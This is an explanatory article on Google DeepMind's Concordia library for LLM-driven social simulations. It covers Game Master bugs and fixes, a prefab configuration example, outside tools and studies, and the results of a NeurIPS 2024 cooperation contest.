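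Early versions of the Game Master could misreport what players said. Until version 1.2.0, the component that determined an event's direct effects could overwrite quotations from players. In version 1.3.0, according to Ecosyste.ms, the developers stopped the Game Master from inventing direct quotations and added optional steps to preserve real ones. These errors spread easily because other agents learn what happened from the Game Master. If Alice says she might pay 3 coins but the event statement describes this as a promise, Bob will respond as if she had promised.

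In version 1.7.0 the developers changed the Game Master's prompt to make the Game Master equivocate less often. The notes do not define "equivocate", but it presumably refers to event statements that leave unclear whether an attempt succeeded. A statement such as "Alice reaches for her purse while Bob considers her offer" does not give the inventory component enough information to determine whether to move any coins, even if it is good storytelling.

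Other failures came from the code around the LLM. For example, the block on duplicate memories could hide Bob's second refusal from the Game Master. Google DeepMind fixed this in version 2.3.0 and also corrected the component that resolves events so that it considered only the attempts of the player whose turn it was.

Version 2.4.0 fixed a crash in the sequential engine that occurred when the LLM returned a name that matched no entity. For example, if the LLM chose "the shopkeeper" to act next but the entity was named "Bob", the lookup failed. The engine now checks the name before looking up the entity.

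The same release lets users stop the LLM from writing observations, to prevent information from leaking. In the bean market, for example, the Game Master's information includes the fact that Alice has exactly 3 coins. An LLM that writes Bob's observation from this information might mention it, and Bob could then set his price at 3. This would look like skilful bargaining, even though Bob had been told how much money Alice had. Users can also supply a function that filters events by place or entity.

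In version 2.1.0, the developers replaced some LLM calls with simple string editing in the components that make observations and send events to the relevant players. Copying a sentence requires no judgement, and an LLM may change the wording. Using code to copy the text prevents such changes, which a better prompt would only make rarer.

Code can also fail when it parses free text. Until October 2024, the inventory component crashed if a player's action contained a colon followed by a space, though a crash is easier to notice than a wrong balance in a plausible story. Until version 2.2.0, a comma inside a multiple-choice option could split the option in two.

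### Scripted scenes

Researchers can also avoid errors by leaving the Game Master less to decide. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) uses Concordia to recreate classic psychology experiments as a series of scenes, each with a fixed place, cast and set of events. In one experiment, a participant spends half an hour turning pegs, and the experimenter then offers the participant money to tell the next one, Bob, that the task was enjoyable. The scene adds a sentence to the participant's memory saying that he or she agrees. The Game Master plays Bob, with instructions to make him pleasantly surprised and then have him mention a friend who found the task boring.

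This makes the runs comparable, but the simulated participant cannot refuse the favour, whereas a real one could. The result is therefore only about how people feel after agreeing, not how many would agree.

A consistent world can still interfere with an experiment. Matyas and colleagues first placed all participants in the same location, such as a café, before their appointment. The location clashed with some participants' personalities and caused psychological conflict before the experiment began. The researchers solved the problem by having each participant generate a suitable starting place.

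### Measured tests

Few studies have measured the Game Master directly. *Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) came closest, using 200 short simulations of two characters. In a typical one, a character asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. The researchers varied which of the two knew about the handle. After each action, the Game Master wrote an event statement and worked out how the event affected the characters. GPT-4o-mini generated these effects and then rated, from 1 to 5, how well they fitted the action and the original scenario. The highest average rating was 2.11.

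Lombardi and Lenci trace some of the failures to the event statement. In one case, the Game Master's reasoning included a character's belief that someone had noticed his sister, but the event statement left it out. The next step relied on that statement and produced an effect that did not fit the scenario. This is a weakness of the design as well as of the LLM, since a summary that omits a belief can cause errors in every later step that depends on it.

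The score deserves less weight because the model graded its own work, although two annotators checked the ratings. The ratings also depended on insight and completeness, so a consistent but dull effect could still score badly. The researchers used a single model in November 2024, before the Game Master became an entity, and did not test whether the Game Master kept track of money or votes. I found no published figures on how often a Concordia Game Master lets a buyer overspend or how much any of the repairs helped.

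Better evidence that code should keep the state comes from outside Concordia. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes an agent, built by Liu and colleagues, that coaches players through a series of competitive matches. The developers moved decisions that depended on the state of the game into rules written in code. The paper reports that, on 200 recorded sessions, human annotators put the coach's accuracy at 83.5%, compared with 20.0% for prompting alone and 26.5% for an agent that could use tools. The coach comments on a game that other software runs, while a Concordia Game Master has to invent much of its world, so a gain of this size may not carry over.

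## How simulations are assembled, documented and used

Since version 2.0.0, users can assemble a Concordia simulation from prefabs without writing any components. A prefab is a ready-made recipe for building an entity from a set of components, with some settings for the user to fill in. Prefabs replaced what earlier versions called factories.

### Building a simulation

This configuration puts Alice and Bob in the snowed-in pub with a Game Master designed for conversations. It leaves out the imports and the code that connects Concordia to an LLM and a text embedder.

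```python
instances = [
    InstanceConfig(
        prefab="basic__Entity",
        role=Role.ENTITY,
        params={"name": "Alice", "goal": "Get Bob to pay for the car"},
    ),
    InstanceConfig(
        prefab="basic__Entity",
        role=Role.ENTITY,
        params={"name": "Bob", "goal": "Avoid paying for the car"},
    ),
    InstanceConfig(
        prefab="dialogic__GameMaster",
        role=Role.GAME_MASTER,
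        params={"name": "conversation rules", "acting_order": "fixed"},
    ),
]

config = Config(
    default_premise="Alice and Bob are snowed in. Bob has crashed Alice's car.",
    default_max_steps=10,
    prefabs=prefabs,
    instances=instances,
)

simulation = Simulation(config=config, model=model, embedder=embedder)
simulation.play(checkpoint_path="checkpoints/")
```

Each instance has a prefab, a role and parameters. Alice and Bob use the same prefab and differ only in their names and goals. The premise describes the opening situation. The two speak in turn because the acting order is fixed.

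To make Alice plan ahead, the user changes one line of her instance:

```python
prefab="basic_with_plan__Entity"
```

Alice's name and goal stay the same, as do Bob, the premise, the Game Master and the engine. But two prefabs may differ in more than the component they are named for. A researcher who wants to attribute a change in Alice's behaviour to planning should first compare the two prefabs, or write one that adds only the plan.

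The agents also need memories of their past, which an initializer can supply. An initializer is a Game Master that runs before the main one, and it can give agents both shared and private memories. For example, only Bob might remember that he was looking at his phone when he crashed. The initializer can also have the LLM write formative episodes for each character. Version 2.2.0 added an initializer that invents an ordinary day for each of two agents and an event that brings them together.

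Defaults can change a simulation's results even if its configuration stays the same. According to the release notes in Google DeepMind's *v2.4.0* (2026), version 2.2.0 raised the default sampling temperature, which controls how much an LLM's answers vary, from 0.5 to 1.0. The developers also noticed that some LLMs, when playing the Game Master, ended simulations sooner than others. They added an option to stop the conversation Game Master from doing this but left it off by default. In a comparison of two LLMs, one set of arguments might therefore be shorter only because the Game Master ended the simulation sooner.

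Because the call to `play` includes a checkpoint path, Concordia saves the simulation's state at the end of a turn. It can rebuild an entity from the prefab's parameters and the data from each component's `get_state()`, and `load_from_checkpoint` resumes the run. A researcher could save the simulation just before Bob refuses to pay, then run the rest twenty times to see how often the two settle their argument. Components left some variables out of their saved data until version 2.4.0 added them, so an agent restored by an earlier version may not match the original.

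### Engineers and designers

Vezhnevets and colleagues based this division of labour on Unity, a widely used video game engine. In Unity, a level designer can make a new kind of creature by attaching components that a programmer has already written and adjusting their settings.

Vezhnevets and colleagues give the example of a designer using Concordia who asks what would happen if a character had a worse memory but a stronger sense of social obligation. An engineer has already written a social norms component as a Python class and exposed the settings a designer is likely to want. The designer combines it with a memory component and adjusts both. The designer can then try many versions quickly while the engineer tests each component separately. They expect one person to do both jobs in most small teams but think the separation still helps.

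The comparison with Unity is weaker for settings that become text in a prompt. If a designer doubles a creature's jump height in Unity, the result is easy to predict. But a sentence that gives Alice a strong sense of obligation may have a large effect in one prompt and none in another, depending on the text that other components supply about her. Prefabs make the change easy, but the designer still has to run the simulation many times to learn its effect.

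### Three kinds of user

The same paper adapts a theory by the game designer Ron Edwards, who sorted tabletop role-players by what they want from a game. Vezhnevets and colleagues sort Concordia's users in a similar way:

- An Evaluationist compares AI systems and needs a fair test, with standard scenarios and clear scores.
- A Dramatist wants a good story. The Game Master might tell the villain what happens in the third act and keep it from the hero.
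- A Simulationist wants a model of something real, in which events follow from their causes.

Some users want synthetic data to train other AI systems. The paper does not count them as a fourth kind of user because the purpose of their data always places them in one of these three. For example, stories for training a model to write better call for a Dramatist's scenario.

These aims conflict within a single scenario. Suppose Carol knows why Bob crashed. A Dramatist would have the Game Master keep her from revealing it until the argument is at its worst. This would ruin the scenario for a Simulationist who wants to know how often friends settle such disputes, because the delay serves the plot. An Evaluationist comparing two negotiating agents would give both the same Bob with the same script. This makes the comparison fair, but real people would respond differently to the two agents.

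Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that a designer must choose one main goal for each scenario, although the library can serve all three. They compare Concordia to a game engine, which can produce a shooter or a puzzle game, though a single game that tried to be both would probably fail. The choice also matters to anyone who reuses a scenario, because a template that produces lively conversations may do so by making its agents more argumentative than real people.

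### Examples, guides and tools

In their 2023 paper, Vezhnevets and colleagues list five examples that came with the library: a small business, a social psychology experiment, a dispute over damaged property, a social plan made through a digital app, and a mayoral election in a small town where one agent ran a smear campaign against a candidate.

The current README, *A library for generative social simulation*, recommends that beginners watch a video tutorial, run the tutorial notebook, and then modify the prefabs to see how the agents' behaviour changes. It also links to a code cheat sheet and lists what each folder contains. Version 2.3.0 added the guides to components and prefabs in February 2026, seven months after the redesign that made prefabs the normal way to build a simulation. Until then, people who needed more than the tutorial had to learn largely from examples and source code.

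Version 2.3.0 also deleted all the files the developers had marked as deprecated. This spares beginners from learning an outdated method, but code written for older versions may no longer run.

In version 2.4.0, the developers added a log viewer and a visual interface in which users can pause a simulation, advance it one step at a time, and edit its state as it runs. Someone debugging the pub scene can correct a false memory and continue the simulation. In an experiment, the researcher would need to record every edit, because the original configuration would no longer be enough to explain the result. The developers also wrote instructions that help AI coding tools such as Claude Code analyse the logs.

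### How much code an example needs

The configuration for Alice and Bob takes about 30 lines, but complete examples are much longer. The United Nations University counted 1,100 to 1,300 lines of Python in standard examples with two to four agents, even though these use built-in prefabs. Examples with custom Game Masters and payoff rules reach 1,600 lines, and research scenarios with large sets of personas exceed 7,000.

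The university has an interest in high line counts because it makes a tool that replaces the code with a web form. The counts are also a poor measure of how much of an example a user must change, and a large set of personas can add thousands of lines without making the program more complicated. Even so, 1,100 lines is too much for most social scientists who do not program, which undermines the claim that designers can work without an engineer.

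Ng Chong developed the tool, called the Concordia Simulation Builder. Users choose prefabs from menus, write goals and memories in text boxes, and start the simulation with a button. The builder has 38 templates, including five adapted from Google DeepMind's examples, which the university says run without the user writing Python. It can repeat a simulation at different temperatures and export the results as a table.

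This is good evidence that a form can capture most of a designer's decisions. But Chong had to write the form, and users still need a programmer to add a new kind of component. Chong's paper evaluates the system on a range of scenarios, which shows what it can run but not how easily a newcomer can use it.

The builder also sets time limits for LLM calls, saves partial results when a run hangs, and lets users resume, none of which Concordia provided. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) gives the example of a two-hour run that fails at step 18 of 20 and no longer has to start again. The released builder installs a fixed copy of Concordia 2.4.0 with two small changes to the Game Master, so its results may differ from those of the official version.

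The builder can use an LLM to read a finished simulation's log and reconstruct the history of the builder's "grounded variables", such as morale or a budget. This could mislead a researcher, because the LLM may get the history wrong. A budget reconstructed afterwards also can't stop agents from overspending, unlike a balance that Concordia checks during the run.

### Why Silisocs left Concordia

Silisocs is a simulator mainly for social media. Some of its developers had earlier built *SandboxSocial* (2025), a simulator that ran on Concordia. In 2026 the Silisocs team replaced the Concordia-style structures that had made its code hard to extend and explain.

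Some of the problems in the Silisocs migration log came from its own code, such as local copies of Concordia's helper classes. Others came from Concordia's design. The Game Master did several jobs through one general method, and the text of each request determined which job it did. Silisocs has a separate slot for each job, so a programmer can see from the slot what a component is for. One component chooses who acts next, another writes observations, and another resolves actions. Concordia's looser arrangement suits a library that has to support both a murder mystery and a market, but Silisocs benefits less from that flexibility because it covers a narrower range of simulations.

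Silisocs still resembles Concordia from the outside, with agents that observe and act in response to action specifications and a Game Master between them and the environment. Silisocs' *Concordia Bridge* describes an optional add-on for running older Concordia agents, prefabs and components. Users have to switch it on for each old module, and the developers intend it only for code that would take a lot of work to rewrite at once. They want new users to need no knowledge of Concordia. According to Silisocs' *Social Simulation Sandbox*, most users describe a scenario in a text configuration file and write no Python, which is close to what Concordia's designers wanted.

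Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) also object, in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, that Concordia does not prescribe how to organise simulations into controlled experiments or vary conditions systematically. Their system adds a study file that records each hypothesis, what the researchers varied and held fixed, and which measurements count as evidence.

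One of their experiments shows why this matters. They tested whether simulated people are more active on social media when an algorithm selects their posts than when the posts appear in chronological order. At first the engine allowed 12 actions per episode. Agents came close to this limit under every condition, and the timelines made no meaningful difference. With a limit of 20, agents averaged 16.91 actions with one of the algorithms and 15.60 without it. Both figures were implausibly high, since agents saw only 10 posts per episode. When the researchers had the agents reason before acting, activity fell to about two actions, and the differences between timelines narrowed or disappeared.

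A designer who treated the engine as finished would have reported that the algorithm had no effect. Interchangeable parts make it easy to change one part at a time, but the effect can depend on all the parts that stay the same, including the LLM. In a simulation of echo chambers by the same researchers, agents running on GPT-4o-mini came to agree with their neighbours in the network (a correlation of 0.411), while similar agents running on Qwen3.5-4B did not (−0.110).

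### A contest with interchangeable agents

The largest outside test of Concordia's modular agents was a contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. It had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents, according to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025). The agents had to cooperate with strangers when both sides would benefit, without letting others exploit them.

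All the teams used the same LLM, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They submitted only the code around it, which the organisers describe as

$$\pi \equiv \mathrm{LLM}(f(o)) \qquad (5)$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes, $f$ is the team's code for turning observations into a prompt, and $\pi$ is the resulting way of choosing actions. Teams could put memory, calculations or rules into $f$, and their agents could call the LLM more than once. Every team used the same LLM, so none could gain an advantage by paying for a better one.

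The organisers built five environments:

| Environment | Situation |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Pub Coordination | Friends prefer different pubs but want to meet, and a pub may be closed |
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over prices |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide whether to strike or keep earning wages |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders |

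Each scenario combined an environment with a set of background characters, some stubborn and others willing to cooperate if their partners did. In resident scenarios, copies of the submitted agent were the majority, which tested whether they kept cooperating when a few outsiders were present. In visitor scenarios, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to work out how the others behaved. Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on 14 hidden ones.

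The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five did significantly better than the "rational agent" that the organisers supplied as a baseline. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

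Several teams said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios, so they may have tuned the agents too closely to those scenarios. The LLM also sometimes produced no useful output. The average reflects what these teams could do with a small model from 2024 and is a poor guide to how well current models cooperate.

The more important result for Concordia's design is that agents from 25 teams could run in the same hidden scenarios, and the best of them could play one another, without anyone rewriting the environments. This supports the claim that agents are interchangeable. The contest did not test whether designers can work without programming, because every team submitted code and prefabs did not yet exist.

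Besides the five environments, version 1.8.9 included other material from the contest, namely scripts for launching and evaluating the scenarios, improved baseline agents, and a way to compute scores scene by scene. The baseline agents were factories, which version 2.0.0 deprecated and version 2.3.0 deleted along with all other deprecated files. Version 1.8.9 is therefore the best starting point for repeating the contest.
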